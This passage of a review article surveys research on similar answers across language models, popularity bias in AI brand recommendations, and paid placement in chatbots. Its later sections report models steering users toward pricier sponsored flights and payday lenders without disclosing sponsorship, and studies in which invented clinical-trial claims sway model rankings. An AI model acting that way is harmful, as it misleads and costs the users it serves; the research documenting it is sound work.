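Instructing models to give diverse answers can create a new common answer. On the question of what Washington gains and loses from Silicon Valley's influence, every model's responses to this instruction included the argument that tech workers are a necessary corrective for government services, which no human writer had made.

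People may hold an argument that appears in the model essays but not in the human ones. The Times debates had about five writers each, which is a tiny sample of human opinion. In a debate about salt shakers on restaurant tables, three models argued for removing them so that people would eat less salt. None of the six writers did, but a public health official could easily make that case.

The small panels also make it hard to say whether recovering half of the human arguments is a poor result. Kim and colleagues don't report how many of one panel's arguments a second panel would have produced, but their figures allow a rough comparison. If 62% of human arguments were unique within their debate, 38% matched an argument by another contributor. A model's varied set, which was about the same size as the panel, matched at least half. By this standard, half is a better result than it first appears,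 although a second panel might match more than 38%, because editors presumably chose the original contributors to disagree.

### Supplying a writer's argument, biography and tone

The third prompt gave the model much more help. It supplied each human contributor's main argument, an anonymised biography and a description of their tone, then asked for an essay as that person would write it. This combined a persona prompt with a perspective prompt. Since the model already had the main argument, this tested whether it would come up with varied reasons for it.

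Kim and colleagues examined the reasons in 16 Times debates where at least three human writers shared a main argument that every model also produced.

| Whose essays | Share of supporting reasons that were unique |
|---|---|
| Different human writers | 41.0% |
| Five models, varied sets | 22.9% |
| One model writing as different contributors | 18.4% |
| Five models, question alone | 9.1% |
| Five models writing as the same contributor | 6.8% |

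The low figure in the last row is expected, because models that follow the same description ought to write similar essays. The 18.4% is more informative, because it shows that one model writing as several different people kept repeating the same reasons. Describing the writer also did not bring the models' reasons much closer to those of the real writers. The overlap between human and model reasons was 43.8% when the prompt contained only the question and 42.9% when it described the writer. When only equivalent reasons counted as matches, describing the writer raised the overlap from 9.7% to 12.8%.

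The design partly explains this. The writers in each comparison agreed on the main argument, so the descriptions differed mostly in biography and tone. A biography might identify someone as a flood engineer without specifying which flood that engineer would write about, and the human writers' reasons often depended on such details. One cited the poor flood-protection studies that came to light with Hurricane Sandy, and another wanted bicycle lanes physically separated from cars. The models' essays more often cited unnamed research or abstract principles, such as the independence of crime laboratories from the police.

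General reasons are easy to reuse because they fit almost any position. In 26 debates with two clear sides, Kim and colleagues compared essays that took strong, opposing stances. Pairs of model essays shared 12.7% of their reasons, about twice the 6.5% shared by pairs of human essays. On whether sport should allow doping, model essays on both sides pointed out that rich athletes and countries can afford better drugs.

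The other two prompts also did little to change the structure of the essays. In the Times debates, the models by default followed a supporting paragraph with a proposal 29% of the time, compared with 12% for human writers, who more often followed it with further support.

### Are invited writers a fair comparison?

According to Wellesley College's *Political Science Professor Urges Reversal of Traditional Debate Format*, the Times invited "knowledgeable outside contributors" to Room for Debate, so the human writers were not a random sample of the public. Editors arranging a debate have good reason to avoid choosing five people who will make the same point. The 65.3% therefore reflects the editors' choices as well as the variety of human opinion, and five randomly chosen people might repeat one another far more.

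The study's most striking comparison, 3.4% for the models against 62% for the human writers, is therefore not the fairest. The models scored 3.4% when they had not been asked to differ from one another. The diversity instruction is more like an editor's invitations, and with it the models scored between 45% and 82%, some above the writers and some below. The models had much more difficulty making the same arguments as the writers than making different ones.

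Editors also leave people out. GOOD's *The New York Times' White People Problem* criticised a Room for Debate discussion of rising wealth inequality because none of its nine financial experts was a person of colour. A model that raised an argument common among Black Americans could get no credit for it when compared with such a debate. The panellists may therefore come from less varied backgrounds than the public, though their arguments may be more varied.

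Using a model to match the arguments is a smaller problem. Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs by hand. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with each of them on 93% of the pairs, and they agreed with each other on 90%. Even if every error were a false match, an argument compared with four others would have only about a 25% chance of wrongly losing its unique status (1 − 0.93<sup>4</sup>). That is too little to explain a gap of more than 60 points, unless Gemini matched the models' arguments much less accurately than the human ones.

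### Different models, similar answers

Public debates are a small part of what people ask chatbots about. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of requests, including slogans, stories and hypothetical questions. They collected 26,000 open-ended queries from real conversations, chose 100 and took 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail.

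They compared the answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two answers is 1 if their lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if the answers have nothing in common. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos when asked for one for a self-help page.

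These similarities are hard to interpret on their own. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated questions, which is 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same question will be more alike than that. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Some convergence remained under this stricter test, since 61% of the pairs that Jiang and colleagues drew from a single model scored above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas.

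Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model record what each metaphor compared time to. Among 2,150 of the original answers, from 43 models, 90% compared it to a river. That is a dominant answer, but people have made the same comparison since antiquity, and neither study collected human answers, so we can't tell whether people would be any more original.

They then tried five new prompts, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, on 15 more recent models. All five made the answers more varied, as measured by embeddings. With the most effective prompts, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. A prompt can evidently change the wording a lot while adding few new ideas.

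Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) provide the missing human comparison in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 23 open models 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people. The models' answers were more alike than people's in every language except Basque.

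No editor had chosen these volunteers for their distinctive opinions, so the result makes it less likely that editing alone explains the gap in the Times debates. The result isn't conclusive, because the models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', and Davey and colleagues adjusted for length only when they compared people with a single model's repeated answers.

Models are becoming more alike by one measure but not by another. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, used embeddings and found that the diversity of answers had fallen over three years of releases. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found the same trend when they used embeddings to compare 15 open models. The distance between different models' answers shrank by 10% from 2024 to 2026. But when they matched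 the answers sentence by sentence, the distance grew by 9.6%.

The sentence-level measure probably captures content better, because it correlated more strongly with people's judgements of whether two answers meant the same thing (0.61 against 0.42). On most measures, though, each model's answers became more similar to one another, which strengthens the case for consulting a second chatbot.

### Which arguments automated raters prefer

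Zhang and colleagues' data did not show whether raters who like familiar text also like common arguments. Kim and colleagues tested this with six automated evaluators. Some were reward models, which score answers during preference training, and others were chatbots instructed to act as judges.

In 102 debates, the researchers compared essays whose main argument also appeared in another essay with essays whose main argument was unique. All six evaluators favoured the common arguments in most debates, with rates of 59% to 75% for human essays and 62% to 72% for model essays. Only one of the 12 results could plausibly be due to chance.

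Most evaluators also preferred the models' writing style. Kim and colleagues found 550 pairs in which a human and a model had made equivalent arguments. Five of the six evaluators preferred the model's essay in at least 89% of debates. The sixth, a reward model trained on creative writing, had no clear preference.

A preference for common arguments isn't necessarily a mistake, since an argument may be common because it is good. One contributor to the cleanliness debate wrote that true peace comes from accepting life's messiness, and a reasonable judge might think this barely answers the question. Kim and colleagues did not measure argument quality separately, so they can't tell whether the evaluators rewarded popularity or merit. The effect on training would be similar either way, because a developer who relied on these scores would push a model towards arguments that others already make.

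Such scores are also least reliable where several answers are good. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, then compared the average ratings with those from reward models and AI judges. The automated ratings followed the human ones less closely when people disagreed about an answer or when answers were similar in quality.

Much of the sameness arises before preference training, so raters are not its only cause. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) traces it back to base models, which also converged on particular metaphors when given certain kinds of prompt.

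## Product recommendations: why well-known brands are named more often

Models that keep comparing time to a river also keep recommending the same brands, and this repetition is worth money to the companies they name. An answer about what to buy usually includes only a few brands, so the buyer may never hear of the others, even if no company has paid to be included. A famous brand already has an advantage in the training text, and it may gain another when the model searches the web.

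### How fame gets into an answer

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained small models from scratch and tested them during training with questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early on, the models picked the name that appeared more often in the training text, which was France. Later they tended to pick a name for its position in the question, and they learned to compare the areas only if the training text contained enough relevant examples. When the researchers evened out how often each country appeared, the early preference for common names became much weaker, so the uneven frequencies were a cause of it.

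The preference for common names shrank during training but never quite disappeared. The tests covered countries, films, universities and people, not brands. The preference could plausibly last longer for brands, because a question about the best running shoe has no correct answer for a model to learn.

Brands a model already knows can also enter its answers through web search, because the model writes its own search queries. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, put 651 questions about American home internet to several systems, including the small OpenAI model GPT-5.4 nano. They first asked that model, without search, which brands it would recommend. If it already associated a brand with a question, it included that brand in its searches 67% of the time, compared with 11% otherwise. In 46% of the cases where it mentioned a brand that the user hadn't, no page it cited contained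 the brand's name.

*Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026) suggests that preference training might instead spread recommendations more evenly, because raters who like even-handed answers reward a model for listing several plausible options. Żatuchin, who is affiliated with the vendor Rankfor.AI, did not measure this effect directly. Any such effect has limits, since at least one brand appeared in 80% or more of the answers on 204 of 250 questions about fields such as consulting and online payments.

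### An audit of three engines

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, measured the result in Italy. They collected shopping-related terms that Italians type into Google, left out any that named a brand, and turned 80 of the rest into questions such as "Which motorbike liability insurance should I choose?" They wrote 20 questions each on insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty.

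The study put each of its 80 questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar, with web search on and off. It asked each question with no information about the buyer and with each of three short buyer descriptions, and ran every combination ten times. This produced 19,200 answers, all from one day in October 2026.

A brand's popularity was measured by how often people in Italy search for its name on Google, so dominance here means popularity with the public. Popular brands probably also appear more often in the models' training text, but outsiders can't count those mentions.

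The engines named brands in the most popular fifth in 1.2% to 5.3% of answers, depending on the engine, and those in the least popular fifth in under 1%. The percentages are low because each sector contains hundreds of brands and few suit any one question. A treadmill maker, for example, is irrelevant to a question about tennis rackets. With search on, the engines mentioned brands in the top fifth, or cited their websites, 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand.

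That average covers only the 1,176 brands that at least one engine had mentioned five times or more, so it excludes companies that the engines never mention. If most of those companies are obscure, the gap between famous brands and the whole market is wider than the measured gap.

Monaco and colleagues measured the bias as a slope, the number of extra mentions per 100 answers associated with a tenfold increase in Google searches for a brand. The slope was 0.87 with the model's web search off and 0.89 with it on, a difference that could easily be chance. They had expected web search to weaken the bias. Retrieval greatly increased the variety of factual claims that Wright and colleagues counted, but here it did not shift mentions away from well-known brands.

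The overall figure does not show how results varied by category and model. GPT's slope for insurance rose from 0.71 to 1.52 when it could search, while its slope for travel fell from 0.70 to 0.54. Gemini searched in only 44% of the calls in which it could, so more than half of its "search on" answers came from memory. When it did search, its slope was 0.95, compared with 1.34 with search off. But Gemini decided when to search, and may have searched on questions where fame matters less.

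Looking things up doesn't remove the bias, partly because GPT is already more likely to name popular brands in its first search. The users named no brands, and GPT writes its first query before seeing any results, so any brand in that query must have come from memory. In travel, 45% of the most popular brands that GPT mentioned were already in its first search, compared with 7% of the least popular. In insurance, the figures were 8% and 1%.

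Memory is only part of the explanation. When two answers came from more similar searches, they also named more similar brands, and this link was almost as strong as the one between searches and sources. Monaco and colleagues had predicted no such link for brands, because they expected the brands to come mostly from memory. For 95.5% of GPT's brand mentions, the name also appeared in at least one page the search had returned. The name could still have come from memory, because searching for a brand already in the model's memory would return pages about it.

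### What describing the buyer changes

Each of the three buyer personas in the audit was three sentences long and covered life stage, experience and attitude to price. One for sport described a parent with young children who had just taken up exercise and wanted to spend as little as possible. A buyer persona describes the customer, unlike a persona prompt, which tells the model whom to play.

| Information about the buyer | Slope | Change, with 95% interval |
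|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | |
| Wants to spend as little as possible | 0.80 | −0.18 (−0.29 to −0.07) |
| Same buyer, different attitude to price | 0.85 | −0.13 (−0.24 to −0.03) |
| Same budget, different life stage or experience | 0.89 | −0.10 (−0.21 to 0.01) |

All three personas slightly reduced the lean towards popular brands, though one of the three reductions could be due to chance. When Monaco and colleagues compared each persona with no persona separately for every engine and sector, only 12 of the 36 differences were significant, and the slope fell in 11 of those. The clearest reductions were in sport, where the budget-minded persona lowered GPT's slope from 1.64 to 1.04.

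The researchers suggest that a persona turns a general request into one with constraints. A question about the best running shoes can be answered with a list of the best-known ones, but a buyer with little money needs shoes that fit the budget. The engines' own searches support this. Excluding insurance, the engines included a word about price in 86% to 96% of search calls with a budget-minded persona, compared with 25% to 46% without one.

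This explanation is plausible but unproven. The slope would also fall if the engines named fewer brands when given information about the buyer. And a persona happy to pay more for good insurance raised GPT's slope from 0.91 to 1.59 but lowered Gemini's from 3.56 to 2.22.

Recommendations of category leaders vary less from buyer to buyer than recommendations of mid-market brands. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) compared the brands recommended to ten buyer personas, such as a solo founder in the United States and a finance manager in Germany. When the buyer changed, 20% to 29% of the recommended category leaders changed, compared with 39% to 75% of the mid-market brands.

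Some of that turnover would have happened anyway. Two sets of answers to the same buyer shared only 42% to 51% of their brands, and the researchers didn't subtract this ordinary variation from the figures for leaders and mid-market brands. The researchers work for Unusual, a vendor in this market. They had no record of what such buyers choose, so their results show a change in which brands appear but can't show that the new ones suit the buyer better.

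Describing the buyer's needs in more detail can bring back a brand that the default answer omits. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six models for up to five brands in categories such as cordless drills and hiking jackets. Given only the category, the models never named Craftsman drills or L.L.Bean jackets, although both are large, established American brands. When the researchers described realistic customers, such as a teacher who wanted a tough, affordable jacket for school trips, Craftsman appeared in 35.4% of lists, but L.L.Bean in only 5.4%.

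When the prompts used language from the brands' marketing, the figures rose to 81.3% and 88.5%. The models evidently had information about both brands but seldom mentioned them otherwise, much as tuned models contain more information about the spread of public opinion than their answers show. However, shoppers who know L.L.Bean's marketing well enough to use its language don't need a chatbot to suggest the brand.

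Malthouse and colleagues say they found little popularity bias. This seems to contradict the Italian audit, mostly because the two studies define popularity differently. Malthouse and colleagues used a market-research score for how readily a brand comes to mind, which was only weakly related to the models' choices, except for cruises. But Google search interest, which Monaco and colleagues use to define popularity, was the strongest predictor of a prominent recommendation. For drills and jackets, the models favoured premium names such as DeWalt and Patagonia over mass-market ones. A brand that people look up a lot is therefore more likely to be recommended than one that everybody has heard of.

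### The same page under a different name

An audit can't show whether an engine favours a brand because of its name or because of its products, so Monaco and colleagues ran an experiment on 24 of their questions. They gave a model five real product pages and asked it to rank them. They kept four pages the same and changed only the names on the fifth, replacing the brand, the product name and every other identifying name. They also tried three rewrites, which made the page better organised, more fluent or more authoritative without adding or removing any facts.

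They used the three engines from the audit plus DeepSeek V3.2, all without web search. They varied the order of the pages so that position couldn't favour any page. The main part of the experiment produced 38,400 rankings.

| Comparison | Places gained, out of five |
|---|---|
| Real brand and product name, against invented ones | 0.44 |
| Real product name, against an invented one under the same real brand | 0.14 |
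| Less-known real brand, against an invented brand | 0.19 |
| Better-known real brand, against a less-known one | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Rewritten text, against the original | 0.02 (not significant) |

On average, the page ranked better under its real names (3.21) than under invented ones (3.65). All four models showed the effect, which was larger in fashion and beauty (0.68) than in sport (0.26). The models might have recognised some pages without their names. When asked to guess the brand, they were right 38% of the time, but the advantage of the real name was no larger on pages they recognised more often.

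More surprisingly, the better-known brand gained only 0.05 places over the less-known one, although it typically had over 200 times as many Google searches. The 95% interval runs from −0.11 to 0.22, so the experiment can't rule out a modest advantage. Still, whether the model recognises a brand name appears to matter more than how famous the name is.

The audit found that fame matters a good deal, which is compatible with the experiment's result. In the audit, a model had to come up with brands itself or search for them, which favours brands that are easy to recall or find. In the experiment, the researchers supplied the pages and the model only had to rank them. Fame may therefore mainly help a brand get onto the list, and have much less effect on how the model ranks it.

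### Can a company write its way in?

Consultants now sell advice, called generative engine optimisation, on how to get chatbots to recommend a company. Much of it concerns how the company should write and format its pages. The failed rewrites in the Italian experiment count against this advice, and they fit earlier results. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested methods such as adding statistics, quotations or a summary for the model. Only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject significantly improved a page's place in the answer. For retail products, the best method raised a page by 0.36 places, while moving the page to the top of the material given to the model raised it by 2.77. These results are for GPT-4o mini, now an old model. No method worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the other model tested.

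The usual advice can seem to work because of which websites follow it. Chen and Koudas found that pages with a block of frequently asked questions received 18.1% more citations than pages without one, but popular websites use these blocks more often. When the researchers compared pages within the same website, they found no significant difference (−3.4%). A title or paragraph that closely matched the questions people ask did help, probably because it made the page easier for the engine's search to find.

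In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three models lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. When the products had the same price, rating, ingredients and number of reviews, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials.

Chu and Hou then compared the real brand with one rival at a time and made the rival's details slightly better. When the details were identical, the models chose the rival about 6% of the time. When its rating was 0.1 stars higher, they chose it 64% of the time. Chu and Hou estimate that a lead of 0.075 stars would have been enough for the rival to be chosen half the time. They conclude that models use a famous name as a tiebreaker and stop relying on it as soon as the products differ in some other way. Claude Sonnet favoured the real brand more strongly, and a better rating alone never raised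 the rival's share above 42.5%.

The rival could also beat the famous brand through its product description. It won 73.3% of the time when the description claimed that dermatologists had helped develop the product and that a peer-reviewed trial had proved it worked. This had the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars. Warnings of limited stock raised the rival's win rate to only 11.6%.

These results conflict less with the Italian ones than they appear to, because Monaco and colleagues allowed no new facts, while Chu and Hou's successful text consisted of made-up facts. When Chu and Hou used only the vague phrase "Formulated with dermatologist input", the rival won just 12% to 15% of the time, depending on the model. A confident tone seems to have little effect without a claim of evidence.

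The choice of outcome also matters. Chu and Hou mostly asked for a single recommendation, so even a slight preference could determine the result every time. In a ranking of five pages, a slight preference would move a page by only a fraction of a place on average. The Italian pages also described real products that differed in many ways, so the name had less influence. Chu and Hou's models included GPT-4o mini, and newer models may be harder to fool with an invented trial.

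Any advantage from such exaggerated claims may not last. When one rival made them, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 19.8%. When all nine rivals made them, it recovered to 93.8%, because the claims no longer set anyone apart. In the mixed lists, invented brands with plain descriptions were never recommended. Puerto and colleagues also found that honest rewriting helps less as more sellers do it.

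### Does fame signal quality?

One defence of models that favour well-known brands is that brands often become famous by being good. Monaco and colleagues acknowledge that established brands tend to have better quality control and more satisfied customers, but did not test this. A buyer who can't judge a moisturiser from its label has good reason to prefer one that millions of people have used.

The defence works well for the most dramatic result, in which CeraVe was chosen every time. Its nine rivals did not exist, and a shopper facing ten identical labels would be sensible to choose the company with a track record. But a good new company would look much the same as those invented rivals to a model trained before it was founded. Favouring known companies can therefore protect each buyer and still make it very hard for new companies to find customers.

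A preference for certain brand names is harder to defend when the names carry no information. Chen and Koudas gave models descriptions of five products and told them that the brand names had been assigned at random. The same description still reached the top three in 80% of GPT-5.4 nano's answers under one name and 39% under another. Fame doesn't explain all of this, since a well-known name can also lower a product's ranking. In a related test, revealing the name of Spectrum, a large cable company, cut its share of top-three places by 33 percentage points, apparently because the model treats it as a poor choice for fibre internet. That association could be useful when the model has little other information, but it shouldn't outweigh a description the model has been given.

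There is little evidence on whether the brands that models recommend are better. *Who Gets Named* (2026) cites an earlier study by Żatuchin that found almost no correlation (0.056) between the quality of a brand's reputation and how often models recommend it. That study covered only 12 brands, so it could easily have missed a strong relationship, and it measured reputation rather than how well the products perform. A better check would compare the recommendations with independent test results for products at the same price, and Monaco and colleagues propose something similar.

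Even if famous brands are better on average, they may be wrong for a particular buyer. DeWalt may well make better drills than Craftsman, but someone who puts up two shelves a year doesn't need the better drill. Average quality is therefore a weaker reason to recommend a famous brand when the buyer has given the model a budget and a purpose than when they have told it nothing.

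## Sponsored recommendations: what paid placement does to answers

Famous brands have an advantage in chatbot answers without paying for it. Companies can now also buy space next to an AI answer, which gives the business running the chatbot a financial interest in what its users buy. The chatbot's answers could then favour whatever is most profitable to that business, even if the product is neither widely written about nor popular.

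### Where the ads appear

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), logged-in adults see ads on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. The more expensive plans have no ads, and free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day. In OpenAI's example, a box labelled as sponsored advertises an enchilada kit below ChatGPT's advice on hosting a shared meal.

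The business has grown quickly. By the end of August it was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (2026) reports that by 21 October it covered 89 countries and had been used by more than 100,000 advertisers. That month OpenAI also introduced picture ads that appear while users wait for ChatGPT to generate an image.

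OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several messages and that an auction helps decide which ad appears. OpenAI promises that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", and it promised to keep ads away from health, mental health and politics during its ad test.

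Other companies also use their AI products for advertising. Google put ads in its AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025 and extended them to 11 more countries by December. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) describes how Google matches those ads to both the user's query and the AI-written answer. Microsoft has designed ad formats for its Copilot assistant, and Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads they see across its apps. In 2026 the US senator Edward Markey questioned seven AI companies about their safeguards and introduced a bill to ban chatbot advertising to minors.

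The main argument for ads is that they pay for free access. Ji and colleagues' mathematical model of a single AI company partly supports this. In the model, ads can fund a useful service for people who would otherwise get none. But ad-free subscribers pay more for the same service, because the cheaper plans they could switch to get worse. A moderate limit on advertising can leave users as a whole better off than a ban or no limit.

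### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can see whether ChatGPT labels an ad and where the ad appears, but they can't confirm OpenAI's promise from the screen because they can't see the system prompt or everything else the model reads before it answers. In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is weak evidence about the answers, since people would go on trusting a slanted answer if they didn't notice the slant.

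Because users can turn ads off, researchers could run a better test. They could ask the same shopping questions many times from free accounts with and without ads, then compare how often the answers recommend advertisers. The test would work only if both groups of accounts used the same model. It would also miss a slower kind of influence, in which a company trains its model to favour products that earn it money and gives that model to everybody.

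In the experiments below, by contrast, researchers wrote their own prompts and measured how models responded to a request to favour sponsors or to an ad in the text they were given. The results show what models can do under those conditions, but they are not evidence that ChatGPT's answers favour its advertisers.

OpenAI's promise about ads in ChatGPT doesn't cover the shopping and travel assistants that other businesses build on its models. The experiments are most relevant to such assistants.

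### A sponsored flight at twice the price

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking website. A system prompt named three sponsoring airlines and asked the model to favour them. The model then received a user's request to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, along with two flights on similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the other cost $500 to $699.

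The researchers picked the airlines at random in each trial, so a model's bias towards a particular airline could not explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of user and reasoning setting (whether the model reasoned before answering). Eighteen of the 23 models chose the sponsored flight more than half the time.

In a second experiment, the user instead asked to book the cheaper flight by name. The researchers recorded whether the model brought up the sponsored flight anyway and, if so, whether it failed to disclose that the airline was a sponsor. The table gives averages across users and reasoning settings.

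| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Brought it up when the user had chosen another | Did not disclose the sponsorship when bringing it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 71% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 74% | 98% |

Claude recommended the sponsored flight least often, 28% of the time, but almost never disclosed the sponsorship. The 28% is an average across answers with and without prior reasoning. Claude never recommended the sponsored flight when it reasoned first, which implies that it did so more than half the time when it answered directly.

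Wu and colleagues describe their system prompt as a suggestion that leaves the decision to the model. This is debatable, because one version reads "Please prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines", and an employee given that message would probably treat it as an order. In the trials without reasoning, the researchers also told the model to add nothing to its flight suggestion, so it could not show both flights or mention the price difference. A high rate of sponsored recommendations may therefore reflect the model following the operator's instructions more than a preference for sponsors.

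But obedience can't explain why models given the same instructions differed so much. Two rewordings of the system prompt made no significant difference to the average rate, so the variation between models doesn't seem to depend on the exact wording. Some developers have evidently trained their models to weigh the user's interests more heavily against such instructions.

### Richer and poorer users

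The prompts also described the customer. Richer customers had jobs such as neurosurgeon or senior attorney, and poorer customers worked in places such as a warehouse or a fast-food restaurant. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of the richer customers and 48.6% of the poorer ones.

The gap was very large for Gemini 3 Pro, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. The paper gives the rate for poorer users as 27%, 8% and 0% in different places, and the rate for richer users as either 74% or 65%. Claude 4.5 Opus treated the two groups almost identically. Reasoning widened the average gap, raising the rate for richer users by 17.5 points and lowering it for poorer users by 9 points, although the drop for poorer users could be due to chance.

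The two groups differed in their needs as well as their wealth. The richer users wanted to go to a concert, take a holiday or see friends, while the poorer ones had to deal with an urgent problem at home or help a relative. A model that is more careful with people in an emergency would produce the same gap even if it ignored income.

To isolate the effect of money, Wu and colleagues told the models how much the user had and what commission the website would earn. They assumed that a flight's price hurts a user in proportion to the share of their money it takes up. An extra $750 is 15% of the money of someone with $5,000, but less than 0.4% for someone with $200,000. They then estimated the chance of a sponsored recommendation as

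*P*(sponsored) = *σ*(*α* + *β*(*c*<sub>n</sub> − *c*<sub>s</sub>)/*w* + *γrc*<sub>s</sub>)

where *c*<sub>s</sub> and *c*<sub>n</sub> are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, *w* is the user's money and *r* is the commission rate. The function *σ* converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The term with *β* becomes more negative as the extra cost takes up more of the user's money, so a model with a high *β* protects poorer users more. A model with a high *γ* responds more to the website's commission.

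When the models reasoned first, most of them responded more to the user's money than to the commission. For Gemini 3 Pro, after scaling to make the two comparable, *β* (the user's money) was 2.57 and *γ* (the commission) was 0.01. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated this test on GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. Increasing the user's money from $500 to $200,000 raised the sponsored rate from 10–15% to about 90%, while increasing the commission from 1% to 20% changed it by at most 7 percentage points.

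The models therefore seem to behave as if overcharging people is acceptable when they can afford it, rather than to maximise the website's income. Some of the increase for GPT-3.5 arose because a user with $500 couldn't buy the sponsored flight. But even a neurosurgeon who can afford that flight gets nothing extra for the additional $750.

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 21.4% of the time even when the user had only enough money for the cheaper one. When the user couldn't afford either flight, the rate rose to 31.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the more expensive flight to poorer users in 93% of trials.

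### Undisclosed sponsors and payday loans

Mentioning a sponsored flight to someone who has already chosen another could be helpful, but not when the sponsored one costs twice as much and has no clear advantage. Wu and colleagues found that some models described the sponsored flight more favourably than the requested one, though they found no false statements about prices, times or stops. Grok 4.1 Fast favoured the sponsored flight in this way about 96% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus hardly ever did.

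Across the models, 65% of the answers that mentioned the sponsored flight left out the sponsorship, and 21% left out the price. The paper calls this concealment, but it measured only whether the information was missing. The system prompt included no instruction to hide or disclose the sponsorship. Still, a traveller reading an answer that omits the sponsorship cannot tell that the airline paid for the mention. Wu and colleagues point out that this could break American rules on deceptive advertising, which cover rankings that look objective but depend on payment.

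Companies may also have a reason not to disclose sponsorship prominently. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which users trusted the AI less when a product they were looking for carried an advertising label, because the AI seemed less neutral. A business can add the label itself, outside the model's text, rather than rely on the model to disclose sponsorship. OpenAI does this in ChatGPT.

The last experiments involved services instead of flights. Wu and colleagues told ten of the models to promote named sponsors when they believed it was "necessary for the user's benefit". In one test, the user asked for help with a maths problem and the sponsors were study services such as Chegg. Every model tried to solve the problem, but Grok 4.1 Fast also advertised a study service in 47% of its answers, Claude 4.5 Opus in 25% and GPT-5.1 in none.

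In the other test, the sponsors were two payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. The users needed money for things such as rent, a car repair or a brother's insulin. Claude promoted a lender in at most 1% of answers, but each of the other nine models did so in at least 60%. GPT-5.1, which had never advertised the study services, promoted a lender in 71% of answers.

The payday result is harder to excuse than the flight result. The system prompt explicitly allowed promotion only when it would benefit the user, so a model could have left the lenders out without violating the prompt. Claude's near-zero rate shows that a model can follow that limit. The models ranked differently in different tests, so a company can't assume that a model that performs well with one kind of sponsor will do so with others.

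### How scoring changed the numbers

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten open models, plus GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o from the original study. They ran 100 trials per model for each experiment, fewer than Wu and colleagues had. On average, the open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The two OpenAI models averaged 53%. All ten open models recommended the sponsored flight more often to richer users, as models in the first study had.

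Maier and colleagues got very different numbers on their first attempt. As in the original study, another AI model read each answer and recorded what the answer recommended. They limited this judge to 64 tokens (a few dozen words), which it used up on hidden reasoning before giving a verdict. Their program then recorded every answer as unclear, and the sponsored rate came out at 4.7%.

Another mistake lowered the measured rate of undisclosed sponsorship to 3%. The judge could read the tested model's private reasoning, where the word "sponsoring" often appeared because the model was repeating its instructions, and the judge counted this as disclosure to the user. In the final results, which excluded the private reasoning, the rate averaged 72% for the open models. A third error left some answers blank because certain models return their text in a different part of the output.

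Even among working judges, the choice of model makes a large difference to the results. Maier and colleagues had three models judge the same 1,000 answers. GPT-4o counted 47% as recommending the sponsored flight, gpt-oss-120b counted 65%, and GPT-4o mini counted 71%. The judges disagreed even more about disclosure. GPT-4o counted undisclosed sponsorship in 33% of the answers and gpt-oss-120b in 5%. Cohen's kappa between these two judges was 0.14, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

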